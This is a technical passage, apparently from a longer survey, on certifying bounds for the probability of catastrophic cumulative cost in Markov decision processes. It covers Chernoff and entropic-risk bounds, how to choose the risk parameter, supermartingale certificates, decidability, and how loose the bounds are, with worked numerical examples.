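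Try W(x) = a^(x+1), which equals 1 when the loop ends at x = −1. Each pass costs 1, so the condition is

e^λ(0.75/a + 0.25a) ≤ 1.

Setting a = √3 minimizes the bracket at 0.866, so e^λ can be as large as 1.1547. Starting from x = 10, the loop takes 22 passes on average. The probability that it takes 100 or more passes is at most 3^5.5 × 1.1547⁻¹⁰⁰, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

Wang and colleagues automate the search for an exponential value that errs on the safe side. Their program handles loops that have no inner loops and whose variables change by bounded random amounts. It first finds a linear function of the variables that falls by at least 1 per pass on average, uses it as the exponent, and then searches for the constants. For a loop with probabilities 0.875 and 0.125, they show that the chance of needing more passes than ten times the starting value of x is at most 1.07 × 10⁻⁷, a computation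 that took about four seconds. An earlier method based on Azuma's inequality, which doesn't use the full distribution of each step, gave a bound of 3.41 × 10⁻⁵.

In a continuous system, such as a vehicle with a real-valued position and speed, an integral replaces the sum over next states. For these systems, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) use a general rule in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*. If a nonnegative function doesn't rise in expectation inside a safe region and is at least 1 outside it, its starting value bounds the probability of ever leaving the region. The rule applies to cost when the state is expanded to (s, y), where y is the cost so far, and the safe region is y < c. If W is at least 1 everywhere, exp(λ(y − c)) W(s) meets the conditions, and its starting value is the bound exp(−λc) W(s₀).

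The exponential form restricts the choice of function. The probability of leaving the region, as a function of the augmented state, also satisfies the rule and gives an exact bound, but it generally depends on both s and y, while the exponential form only requires a function of s. Abate and colleagues search for polynomial functions and control policies at the same time by passing the inequalities to a solver for real arithmetic, and their examples have infinitely many states.

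Because solvers of this kind scale poorly, researchers have looked for certificates in the value functions that reinforcement learning produces. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, if a policy satisfies a temporal-logic specification (such as "keep returning to the charger") with probability 1, its value function encodes a certificate that it does. The paper tests this on finite grid worlds by computing the value function and then checking the certificate's conditions. Its theorems don't cover probabilities of high cost. For exponential utility, the exact W is itself a certificate, because it satisfies the required inequality with equality. A learned approximation can violate the inequality in some states, so it still has to be checked.

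### Discounted totals and the nested value

Discounting later costs and ending the run at random can give entropic risks that differ by an unlimited amount. Su and colleagues show this with a single state, a cost of 0.2 per step and a discount factor of d = 0.9. The discounted costs of every run total exactly 2, so the entropic value is 2 at every λ. If the run instead continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the mean total cost is still 2, but the entropic value rises with λ and is infinite once λ reaches about 0.53.

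If the discounted total D really is the quantity of interest, the recursion needs a correction. Write ρ_λ[X] for the entropic value of a random cost X at risk parameter λ. For expected values the planner can move the factor d outside the expectation, but ρ_λ[dX] isn't d ρ_λ[X]. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, use the identity

ρ_λ[dX] = (1/λ) ln E[exp(λdX)] = d ρ_{λd}[X].

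Each time the factor d moves outside, the risk parameter inside shrinks by d. After t steps it is λd^t, and the recursion is

V_t(s) = ρ_{λd^t}[g + d V_{t+1}(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state. With V_T = 0 at the end of a run of T steps, V_0 is the entropic value of D. For infinite runs, Hau and colleagues compute a policy within δ of the optimum in time proportional to S²A log(1/δ). A verifier can make the result err on the safe side by replacing V_T = 0 with g_max/(1 − d), where g_max is the largest step cost. No continuation can have a higher discounted cost than that.

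The nested entropic value keeps λ constant:

N_t(s) = ρ_λ[g + d N_{t+1}(S′)].

It is never smaller than the entropic value of D. The proof works backwards from the end, where N_T and V_T are equal. Suppose that N_{t+1} is at least V_{t+1} in every state. Then

N_t(s) = ρ_λ[g + d N_{t+1}(S′)] ≥ ρ_λ[g + d V_{t+1}(S′)] ≥ ρ_{λd^t}[g + d V_{t+1}(S′)] = V_t(s).

The first inequality holds because raising every possible cost can't lower the entropic value. The second holds because the entropic value never falls as the risk parameter rises, and λ is at least λd^t. The argument applies to a fixed policy. Because it holds for each action, it also applies to the minimum and maximum over actions.

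Therefore exp(−λ(c − N_0)) is a valid upper bound on P(D ≥ c), though looser than the bound from the entropic value of D. For the hurried agent in the 1,000-step run, which has an incident with probability 0.005 per step, the nested value is 0.86 and the entropic value is 0.66 when d = 0.99 and λ = 1. Using the nested value raises the bound on P(D ≥ 10) from 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the run is infinite and the step costs are independent and Gaussian with the same variance, the gap between the nested value and the mean is 1 + d times the gap between the entropic value and the mean, which is less than twice as large.

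In exchange, the nested value is easier to compute for infinite runs, because every step uses the same equation. If iteration starts from g_max/(1 − d) in every state, the values can only fall, so the verifier can stop at any round and still have an upper bound. Hau and colleagues object to nested risk measures in general because these depend on how the model produces the total as well as on the total's distribution. Two agents with the same distribution of D can therefore have different nested values. That makes the nested value a poor description of risk, but the bound is still valid.

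For papers that maximise rewards the inequality reverses, and the nested value is never larger than the entropic value of the discounted reward.

### Deciding whether the value passes a threshold

A computer may not always be able to decide exactly whether a requirement such as ρ(λ) ≤ 3.09 holds, because exponentials of simple numbers are irrational. A program can calculate them to any number of digits, but if ρ(λ) seems to equal the threshold, more digits may never settle whether it does.

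Baier and colleagues studied this problem for nonnegative rewards, including games against an opponent. If the base of the exponential is e, their general method always gives an answer provided that Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture, which is unproved, concerns the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. If the base and all the other inputs are rational, the problem is decidable without the conjecture, in memory polynomial in the size of the input. For MDPs with small whole-number rewards and a simple rational risk parameter, the time is also polynomial.

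Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti (2026), in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*, removed the need for the conjecture when the probabilities, rewards and thresholds are rational, in work first presented at a conference in 2025. They observed that, after some rescaling, the only exponentials in the problem are whole-number powers of one fixed number, such as e^−λ. Number theory gives a minimum distance from zero for any nonzero value of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients at a number of this type, so a sufficiently precise calculation can determine whether the value is zero. With base e and a fixed algebraic risk parameter (a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients), the problem can be solved in at most exponential time. It remains decidable if the risk parameter is part of the input.

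These results carry over to costs when the number of steps is fixed. If the reward for each step is g_max − g, the total reward is T g_max − J, and the exponential moment of the cost differs from that of the reward only by the known factor exp(λT g_max). This substitution fails for runs of random length, because the total reward then also depends on the length of the run. Baier and colleagues leave open the general case, without their restriction on signs.

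In practice, an exact comparison of the value with the threshold matters only when the two agree to many digits. For example, a verified upper bound of 3.08 is enough to show that the value meets a requirement of at most 3.09. For MDPs with nonnegative rewards, Baier and colleagues show how to approximate the optimal value to within any ε in time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of digits, as long as the products of risk parameter and reward are neither very large nor very small.

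## Choosing the risk parameter for a fixed policy

The Chernoff bound holds at every λ > 0 for which M(λ) is finite, but its size depends heavily on λ. For the careful agent in the 1,000-step run, with c = 10, raising λ from 1 to 2.31 lowers the bound from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁷.

### A sweep over λ

The agent's exponential moment is M(λ) = (1 + 0.001(e^λ − 1))^1000, and the bound is B(λ) = exp(−10λ) M(λ).

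| λ | ρ(λ) | B(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 3.18 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2.31 | 3.91 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 6.30 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3.5 | 9.03 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 13.05 | about 200,000 |

The bound falls to a single minimum and then climbs steeply, passing 1 at λ ≈ 3.64, where ρ(λ) reaches the catastrophic level.

For a fixed policy the curve always has this shape, because ln B(λ) is convex. Take any λ₁ and λ₂ and a weight v between 0 and 1. Hölder's inequality gives

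M((1 − v)λ₁ + vλ₂) ≤ M(λ₁)^(1−v) M(λ₂)^v.

Taking logarithms shows that ln M is convex. Since ln B(λ) = ln M(λ) − λc differs from it only by a straight line, ln B is convex too. A convex function has no local minimum that isn't also its global minimum, so a one-dimensional search can't get stuck in the wrong place. (This can fail when the policy changes with λ.)

### The condition for the best λ

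The slope of ln M is

(ln M)′(λ) = E[J exp(λJ)] / E[exp(λJ)].

This ratio is the mean cost under the tilted distribution, which reweights every run in proportion to exp(λJ). The slope of ln B is therefore the tilted mean minus c, so the tilted mean equals c at the best λ.

Under the tilted distribution, each step of the 1,000-step run causes an incident with probability

q = 0.001e^λ / (0.999 + 0.001e^λ).

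The condition 1000q = 10 gives q = 0.01, so e^λ = 10.09 and λ = 2.31.

The tilted mean also explains why the bound is poor at both ends of the table. At λ = 0.1 the mean is 1.1 incidents, so M(λ) mostly reflects ordinary runs. At λ = 4 it is 52 incidents, so runs with around 52 incidents dominate M(4), even though a run with exactly 52 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹. At the best λ, the weight centres on runs that just reach the catastrophic level.

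If J isn't constant, the tilted mean rises strictly with λ, so at most one λ satisfies the condition. *Bernstein-Type Bounds for Beta Distribution* (2021) relies on this uniqueness and notes that the resulting equation for the beta distribution seems to have no solution in elementary functions. The usual way to find λ is by numerical search.

When M(λ) is finite everywhere, the tilted mean rises from E[J] at λ = 0 towards the maximum possible cost, so a solution exists when c lies strictly between them. As λ grows, the bound approaches zero if c is above the maximum and P(J = c) if c equals it. For the underwater vehicle that always takes the strait, a catastrophic level of 14 kWh would give a bound approaching 5%, the exact probability of a catastrophic cost.

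### Searching for it

A second recursion alongside the one for M(λ) gives the slope. Let D_k(s) be the expectation of J exp(λJ) for the cost still to come with k steps left, starting from D_0(s) = 0. Then

D_k(s) = Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(λg) (g W_{k−1}(s′) + D_{k−1}(s′)),

and D/W at the starting state is the tilted mean. If it is below c, λ should go up, and if it is above c, λ should come down.

Software for differential privacy routinely does this kind of search. Differential privacy limits how much a released result can reveal about any one person, and the total privacy loss is a random variable that corresponds to J. *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan, 2018) doubles a trial λ until it has passed the minimum and then bisects. In the 1,000-step run, the search tries 1, 2 and 4, then 3, 2.5 and 2.25. The sixth value already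 gives a bound within 2% of the best.

The search for λ can use ordinary arithmetic. An error in the slope may lead to a slightly worse λ, but the bound at that λ is still valid, so only the final value needs upward rounding or a checked supermartingale.

For a starting guess, use the approximation that the tilted mean is E[J] + λVar(J) when λ is small. Setting this equal to c gives

λ ≈ (c − E[J]) / Var(J).

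The guess for λ is exact when the cost is Gaussian. For the vehicle on the always-strait policy, the guess is 1.5/3.25 = 0.46, which gives a bound of 0.84. The best λ is 0.31, which gives a bound of 0.77.

With rare incidents the guess can be far too high, because a long upper tail makes the tilted mean rise faster than a straight line. In the 1,000-step run the guess is 9.0, where the bound exceeds 10^900. For rare, independent incidents that cost 1 each, ln(c/E[J]) is a much better guess, and it gives 2.30 here. For the patrol robot with a catastrophic level of 500, the original guess is 0.040, where M(λ) is infinite. The search should treat an infinite value as a sign that λ is too high. The robot's best λ is 0.00805, which gives a bound of 9%.

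Using the same approximation in place of the calculation is unsafe. Moldovan and Abbeel show that the lowest cost level certifiable at probability δ is E[J] + √(2 ln(1/δ) Var(J)) for a Gaussian cost, but for other distributions the formula is only accurate as δ approaches 1. For the 1,000-step run and δ = 10⁻⁴, it gives 5.3, while the lowest level the Chernoff bound certifies is 7.8. The 5.3 figure is wrong because the agent has 6 or more incidents in about 6 runs out of 10,000, which exceeds the 1 in 10,000 that δ allows.

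A verifier who prefers a grid can work out how fine it has to be. If costs are never negative, M(λ) never falls as λ rises, so lowering λ by η raises the bound by a factor of at most exp(ηc). With c = 10, a spacing of 0.01 costs at most 11%. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues prove a similar result for totals that can have either sign. They also limit how far the grid has to extend: if the cost reaches some x > c with probability at least p, then

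B(λ) ≥ p exp(λ(x − c)),

which is above 1 once λ exceeds ln(1/p)/(x − c). For the vehicle, which uses 14 kWh with probability 0.05, no λ above 0.75 can help.

When δ is fixed and the verifier wants the lowest certified cost level, *RASR* (2022), a paper on risk-averse planning with an uncertain model, bounds the error from searching over a grid of λ values. If the best λ lies between neighbouring grid values a < b, the lowest level found on the grid is at most ln(1/δ)(1/a − 1/b) above the best one. For a single policy, the level is also convex in 1/λ, so any local minimum is the global minimum.

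### Why a small λ cannot certify a rare catastrophe

If costs are never negative, exp(λJ) is at least 1, and so is M(λ). The bound is then at least exp(−λc) however good the policy is. To certify a probability δ with it, the verifier needs

λ ≥ ln(1/δ) / c.

For c = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶ this requires λ to be at least 1.38, which is necessary but not sufficient. Because ρ(λ) is at least the expected cost, a stronger necessary condition is λ ≥ ln(1/δ)/(c − E[J]), which gives 1.54 and also holds when some costs are negative. The values of λ that certify 10⁻⁶ range from 2.08 to about 2.52.

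Planners often choose λ for other reasons, such as good average behaviour. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to cross a grid beside a cliff, where each step costs 1 and a fall costs 30. With a risk parameter of 10⁻⁴, one of its two methods behaves much like risk-neutral learning. The training objective is a discounted surrogate, but even the exact, undiscounted value at λ = 10⁻⁴ could not give an upper bound below exp(−0.003), or about 99.7%, on the probability that total cost reaches 30.

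The paper's other setting, λ = 10, is likely to fail in the opposite way. If runs costing 32 or more have a probability above e⁻²⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻⁹), the bound exceeds 1. Both settings can be reasonable for comparing behaviour, but neither was chosen to match a catastrophic level.

Numerical instability is another reason to avoid large values of λ. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, trained networks to predict the exponential of the total reward in CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. They tried risk parameters of ±0.1 and ±1. The predictions were almost zero for the negative parameters and extremely large for the positive ones, and only one of the four settings led to an optimal policy. All four worked once the network represented the logarithm instead. A designer who shrinks λ to avoid this instability may get a stable value that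 gives no useful bound on the probability of catastrophic cost.

The λ that the condition requires depends on the unit of cost. If a planner normalises costs so that the catastrophic level is 1, they can't certify any probability below e⁻¹, or about 37%, with λ = 1, and certifying 10⁻⁶ requires a λ of at least 13.8. Searching over λ removes the dependence on units, which is one reason Su and colleagues prefer the entropic value-at-risk to an entropic value at a fixed λ.

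### The price of a wrong choice

For a Gaussian cost with mean m and variance v,

ln B(λ) = −λ(c − m) + λ²v/2.

The best λ is λ* = (c − m)/v, and there ln B = −(c − m)²/(2v). Call this −E. Substituting λ = (1 + ε)λ* gives

ln B = −E(1 − ε²).

A relative error of ε in λ therefore reduces the size of the exponent by a fraction ε². If the best bound is 10⁻⁶, a 10% error in λ gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and a 50% error gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Doubling λ from its best value gives a bound of 1.

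For a Gaussian cost, setting λ too high loosens the bound as much as setting it too low by the same amount. In the 1,000-step run, setting it too high is much worse. A λ 50% below the best value raises the bound from 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, while one 50% above raises it to 1.7 × 10⁻². When the cost has a long upper tail, erring towards a low λ is therefore safer.

Near the minimum, the general rule is

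ln B(λ) ≈ ln B(λ*) + (λ − λ*)²V/2,

where V is the variance of J under the tilted distribution at λ*. In the 1,000-step run, V is 9.9, about ten times the ordinary variance, so the minimum is narrower than the ordinary variance suggests. A 10% error in λ raises the bound by about 30%.

### Trying many values

If each M(λ) is exact or a proven upper bound, we can compute B(λ) for many values of λ, and the smallest is still a valid bound on P(J ≥ c). We don't need the correction that statisticians usually make when they try many analyses and keep the best, because that probability is a fixed number and every B(λ) is at least that large.

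The proofs at different λ can also be unrelated. In *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, Bok (2026) uses this freedom to analyze a private training algorithm. Methods that track the whole distribution of privacy loss need a single worst case that covers every threshold, whereas a method based on exponential moments can use a different worst case for each risk parameter. Converting the moments to a probability loses information, yet Bok's moment-based guarantee is tighter for some training settings. Similarly, a verifier of an MDP can look for a new supermartingale at each λ.

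A bound computed from sampled data has some chance of being false. Alquier's tutorial, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), covers bounds on the error of predictors learned from data, and describes choosing λ based on the data as "not allowed" in the basic bound. The usual remedy is to fix a list of L values of λ before seeing the data and add up the chances that their bounds are false. In *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025), this replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(L/δ), where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is false. With δ = 10⁻³ and 100 values, the term rises from 6.9 to 11.5.

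### When only one value is available

Sometimes a verifier has a reported value ρ(λ₀) and no access to the model. Since ρ never falls as λ rises, ρ(λ₀) is an upper bound on ρ at every smaller λ and a lower bound at every larger one.

A known maximum cost j_max supplies the missing limits. For λ > λ₀,

exp(λJ) ≤ exp(λ₀J) exp((λ − λ₀)j_max).

Taking expectations and logarithms gives

ρ(λ) ≤ (λ₀ρ(λ₀) + (λ − λ₀)j_max) / λ.

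For λ < λ₀ the same expression is a lower limit. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues use inequalities of this type to find ranges of the risk parameter over which the best policy can't change. For the vehicle, with ρ(0.5) = 9.74 and a maximum of 14 kWh, they give:

| λ | Lowest possible ρ(λ) | Highest possible ρ(λ) | Actual ρ(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.90 | 9.74 | 9.14 |
| 0.4 | 8.68 | 9.74 | 9.43 |
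| 0.6 | 9.74 | 10.45 | 10.06 |
| 1 | 9.74 | 11.87 | 11.19 |

The lower limits help the verifier decide whether to request another computation. Computing the value at λ = 0.4 couldn't bring the vehicle's bound below exp(−0.4 × 1.32), or 0.59. For the 1,000-step agent, ρ(1) = 1.717 implies that the verifier needs a λ of at least 13.8/8.283 = 1.67 to certify a bound of 10⁻⁶, so any computation it requests should use a λ above 1.67.

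The upper limits on ρ(λ) don't improve the certificate B(λ₀). When ρ(λ₀) is below c, using ρ(λ₀) as the limit at a smaller λ gives the bound exp(−λ(c − ρ(λ₀))), which is larger than B(λ₀). At a larger λ, the limit based on the maximum cost j_max gives B(λ₀) exp((λ − λ₀)(j_max − c)), which is at least B(λ₀) if the cost can reach c.

Nonnegative costs do allow one improvement at λ₀ itself. Applying Markov's inequality to exp(λ₀J) − 1, which is then never negative, gives

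P(J ≥ c) ≤ (M(λ₀) − 1) / (exp(λ₀c) − 1).

In the 1,000-step run, this lowers the bound only slightly at λ = 1, from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, but lowers it from 41% to 6.5% at λ = 0.1. As λ₀ goes to 0, the formula tends to E[J]/c, so the bound at a small λ still can't show that catastrophe is rare unless the expected cost is a tiny fraction of c.

No bound derived from M(λ₀) alone can be tighter, because a cost that equals c with exactly this probability, and 0 otherwise, has the same M(λ₀). This cost never exceeds c, so knowing j_max doesn't rule it out.

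## How loose the bound is and what makes it looser

For the careful agent in the 1,000-step run, the best Chernoff bound on the probability of 10 or more incidents is 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. The number of incidents follows a binomial distribution, so a short program can compute the true probability, 1.07 × 10⁻⁷. The looseness factor, which is the bound divided by the true probability, is 7.2. Factors of this size are normal when the total builds up from many small, independent costs. The factor can reach the hundreds of thousands when a single event can push the total far past the catastrophic level.

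### Many small costs

If J is Gaussian and c lies z standard deviations above its mean, the best bound is exp(−z²/2). For z above 1, this bound is between z√(2π) and z√(2π)/(1 − 1/z²) times the true probability. This follows from standard inequalities for the Gaussian tail, which *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities* (Györfi, Harremoës and Tusnády, 2012) uses in a proof.

| Standard deviations | True probability | Best bound | Looseness factor |
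|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.135 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0111 | 8.2 |
| 4.75 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.4 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 15.4 |

A factor of 12 in probability corresponds to a much smaller error in cost. The true probability falls to 10⁻⁶ at 4.75 standard deviations, while the bound falls to 10⁻⁶ at 5.26. An owner who relies on the bound therefore leaves a margin about 11% wider than necessary.

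The two views differ because the best bound falls exponentially as c rises. A small increase in c lowers ln B(λ) by λ per unit of cost, and the resulting change in the best λ has no first-order effect. Raising c by only about ln(K)/λ therefore offsets a looseness factor of K. In the 1,000-step run, raising c from 10 to 10.84 lowers the bound to 1.07 × 10⁻⁷.

Rounding to whole incidents can remove even that gap. Nine or more incidents occur in 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ of runs, so the lowest number that the agent reaches with probability at most 10⁻⁶ is 10, and the Chernoff bound also gives 10. For a probability of 10⁻⁴, the bound gives 8 incidents when the correct number is 7. An owner who can still choose the size of the battery loses little by using the bound, but one who multiplies the bound on the probability by the price of a vehicle to estimate yearly losses gets a figure several times too high.

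### Where the factor comes from

An exact formula connects the bound to the truth. The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of each run by exp(λJ)/M(λ). To undo this, multiply by M(λ)exp(−λJ). Adding up the runs that reach c gives

P(J ≥ c) = B(λ) × E_λ[exp(−λ(J − c)); J ≥ c],

where E_λ is the expectation under the tilted distribution and the condition after the semicolon means that all other runs count as zero. *Total progeny in killed branching random walk* (2009) uses an identity of this kind to derive sharper estimates for long sums.

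The looseness factor is one divided by the expectation on the right. Runs with totals below c contribute nothing to this expectation, runs with totals of exactly c contribute their full weight, and runs with totals above c contribute less the further they exceed it. In the 1,000-step run at the best λ, the tilted distribution assigns a probability of 12.6% to exactly 10 incidents and 11.4% to 11, but runs with 11 incidents count for only a tenth of their weight. The sum over all totals is 0.138, so the looseness factor is 1/0.138, or about 7.2.

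The factor is 1 only if every tilted run has a total cost of exactly c. This happens in the limit of large λ when c is the highest possible total. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) lists this case among the few exact ones for sums of 0–1 variables.

*Enhancing Markov and Chebyshev's inequalities* (2023) tightens the bound by leaving runs below c out of E[exp(λJ)]. In the 1,000-step run at λ = 2.31, this lowers the bound from 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. However, calculating the restricted expectation requires the distribution of J from c upwards, and a verifier who has that can calculate P(J ≥ c) directly.

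### Long runs with independent steps

Let a run have n independent steps with the same cost distribution, and let c = an, where a is above the mean cost of a step g. The best bound is exp(−nI(a)), with

I(a) = max over λ of (λa − ln E[exp(λg)]).

Cramér's theorem gives the limit of the true probability:

−(1/n) ln P(J ≥ an) → I(a) as n → ∞.

The exponent in the Chernoff bound is therefore exactly right for long runs, and *Improving Pearson's chi-squared test* (2023) presents the theorem as one precise meaning of the claim that Chernoff bounds are tight. But the theorem concerns only the exponents, so the looseness factor can still grow with n, as long as its logarithm becomes negligible relative to n.

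Bahadur and Rao worked out the growth in 1960. Let λ* be the best λ and V the variance of J under the tilted distribution at λ*. In the form that Györfi and colleagues give, their result makes the looseness factor approximately

λ*√(2πV).

V is proportional to the run length n, so the factor grows like √n. If step costs are multiples of a fixed amount d, (1 − exp(−dλ*))/d replaces λ*.

The exact formula above explains both parts. For a long run, the tilted distribution is close to a Gaussian centred on c, so its density at c is about 1/√(2πV). The weights exp(−λ*(J − c)) become negligible within a few multiples of 1/λ* above c, and the area under them is 1/λ*. Multiplying this area by the density gives a weighted tail probability of about 1/(λ*√(2πV)), which shrinks as the tilted distribution spreads out.

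For the 1,000-step run, V is 9.9 and the correction for whole-number costs replaces 2.31 with 0.901. The formula then gives a factor of 7.1, and the true factor is 7.2. With 100,000 steps and a catastrophic level of 1,000, the formula gives a factor of 71. The bound in that case is about 10⁻⁶¹¹, and the error has the same effect as shifting the catastrophic level by fewer than 2 incidents.

Dividing a certified bound by this factor would be unsafe, because the formula is an approximation and can err in either direction. Dividing by 7.1 happens to give 1.09 × 10⁻⁷, slightly above the true probability. A verifier who forgot the whole-number correction would divide by 18 and get 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, less than half the true probability. Bahadur and Rao's formula is also derived for a fixed level *a* as *n* grows. *Sharp large deviation results for sums of independent random variables* (2012) derives expansions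 that remain uniform when the level moves closer to the mean.

For steps that cost 0 or 1, proven corrections exist. Zhu, Li and Hayashi (2022), in *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities*, point out that no constant limits the ratio of the Chernoff bound to a binomial tail. They derive explicit upper and lower bounds that always lie within a factor of 89/44, or about 2.02, of each other. In the 1,000-step run they lie much closer together:

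| Method | Result | Proven upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chernoff bound | 7.78 × 10⁻⁷ | yes |
| Bahadur–Rao, whole-number form | 1.095 × 10⁻⁷ | no |
| Gaussian refinement by Györfi and colleagues | 1.078 × 10⁻⁷ | no |
| Upper bound by Zhu and colleagues | 1.075 × 10⁻⁷ | yes |
| Exact | 1.074 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Lower bound by Zhu and colleagues | 1.074 × 10⁻⁷ | no, a proven lower bound |

Zhu and colleagues also quote a simpler lower bound on the tail. It implies that the looseness factor for k incidents in n steps is at most √(8k(n − k)/n), which is 8.9 here.

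Less precise corrections cover other distributions. Hoeffding's 1963 inequalities bound sums of independent, bounded costs. Bentkus (2004) reports in *On Hoeffding's Inequalities* that nobody improved them until Talagrand inserted missing factors in 1995. In *A Reversion of the Chernoff Bound*, Theodosopoulos constructs lower bounds on the tail from exponential moments alone. A verifier can use these to put an upper limit on the looseness factor without knowing the true probability.

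### Long runs in a Markov chain

In an MDP under a fixed policy, the state links each step to the next. For a finite chain in which every state can reach every other, the role of E[exp(λg)] passes to r(λ), the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries P(s′|s)exp(λg). Over n steps M(λ) is approximately v(s₀)r(λ)ⁿ, where v is the corresponding eigenvector, suitably scaled, and s₀ is the starting state. Moulos and Anantharam (2019), in *Optimal Chernoff and Hoeffding Bounds for Finite State Markov Chains*, give the matching estimate of the true probability:

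P(J ≥ an) ≈ v(s₀) exp(−nI(a)) / (λ*√(2πnσ²)).

Here I(a) is the maximum of λa − ln r(λ) over λ, and σ² is the second derivative of ln r at the λ that attains this maximum. Costs that are multiples of a fixed amount need the same correction as before. Since v(s₀) appears in both M(λ) and the probability, it cancels from the looseness factor, which again grows like √n.

Moulos and Anantharam also prove a bound that holds for every n. Under conditions on which transitions are possible,

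P(J ≥ an) ≤ K exp(−nI(a)),

where K depends on the chain and its costs but not on a or n. With independent steps K is 1. If every transition has positive probability, K is at most the largest ratio P(s′|s)/P(s′|u) over all states s, u and s′. For an agent whose chance of an incident is 0.0009 after a quiet step and 0.009 after an incident, K is at most 10. No factor that shrinks with n could replace K at every a, since a total near its mean is exceeded about half the time. A verifier who computes M(λ) with the exact recursion doesn't need K, because M(λ) already reflects the starting state.

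For infinite state spaces, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2003), in *Spectral Theory and Limit Theorems for Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*, prove the same kind of estimate when costs are bounded, the chain settles into its long-run behaviour exponentially fast, and a is close enough to the mean. They note that even the exponent can't in general be extended to all levels, so a catastrophic level far above the mean may fall outside the theory. The Chernoff bound is still valid there, but its exponent isn't guaranteed to be right.

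### The penalty for overshoot

Large single costs spoil this picture even in short, simple runs. The inequality that limits how high a λ is worth trying also shows why. For any level x, exp(λJ) is at least exp(λx) when J ≥ x and is never negative, so M(λ) ≥ exp(λx)P(J ≥ x) and

B(λ) ≥ P(J ≥ x) exp(λ(x − c)).

For any cost x above c, the bound must exceed the probability of reaching x by a factor that grows exponentially with x − c. The verifier can reduce this factor only by lowering λ, but with a low λ it can't certify that a catastrophe is rare.

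Suppose the total cost is m with probability p and 0 otherwise. The exceedance probability is p whenever c is between 0 and m, but the best bound depends strongly on m. With p = 10⁻⁶ and c = 10:

| Cost of the disaster (m) | Best λ | Best bound | Looseness factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no finite best | tends to 10⁻⁶ | tends to 1 |
| 12.5 | 1.22 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.0020 | 2,000 |
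| 100 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 350,000 |

To derive the general formula, write f = c/m and

B(λ) = (1 − p)exp(−λc) + p exp(λ(m − c)).

For f between p and 1, setting the derivative to zero gives exp(λm) = f(1 − p)/((1 − f)p). Substituting this back gives the best bound:

(p/f)^f × ((1 − p)/(1 − f))^(1−f).

For a fixed f, the ratio of the bound to the true probability p grows like p^−(1−f) as p shrinks, so no constant factor limits how loose the bound can be. With m = 2c, the best bound is almost exactly 2√p, so a disaster with a probability of 10⁻¹² gets a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is two million times too high.

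The bound is loose because M(λ) combines how often a disaster happens with how much it costs. At λ = 0.69, a cost of 20 with probability 10⁻⁶ adds about as much to M(λ) as a cost of 10 with probability 10⁻³. Someone who knows only the value can't tell which case holds, so they have to allow for the more frequent disaster.

In such cases a cruder bound can be far better. Markov's inequality applied directly to J gives E[J]/c, which is 10⁻⁵ for the disaster that costs 100. For nonnegative costs, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) goes further by allowing negative risk parameters. For any a > 0,

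P(J ≥ c) ≤ (1 − E[exp(−aJ)]) / (1 − exp(−ac)).

As a grows, the right-hand side tends to P(J > 0), which is exactly 10⁻⁶ in every row of the table. For the careful agent, P(J > 0) is too large to be a useful bound, because 63% of its runs have at least one incident.

When costs are never negative, the verifier can also remove some overshoot from the model by replacing every step cost g with the smaller of g and c. This changes the total only if some step costs more than c, and then both the original and the new total are at least c. The exceedance probability therefore stays the same, and the recursion still runs on the ordinary states. In the table, this change makes every row the same as the first.

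### A rare disaster on top of routine costs

Capping step costs doesn't help when routine costs cause the overshoot. If the careful agent faces, besides its ordinary incidents, a single possible disaster that costs exactly 10 and happens in one run in a million, independently of everything else, the true exceedance probability rises from 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

If M₀(λ) is the exponential moment of the routine incidents, the new bound is very nearly

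exp(−10λ)M₀(λ) + 10⁻⁶M₀(λ).

The first term covers runs without the disaster, and the second covers runs with it. At λ = 2.31, the best value for routine incidents alone, the first term is 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. But M₀ is about 8,500, so the second term is 0.0085. A disaster that happens once in a million runs makes the bound at this λ about 11,000 times higher.

The best compromise is λ ≈ 1.42, where the terms are 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. Their sum, 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, is 35 times the true probability. The disaster term is still 23 times too high because any routine incident in the same run makes it overshoot. The routine term is 20 times its best value.

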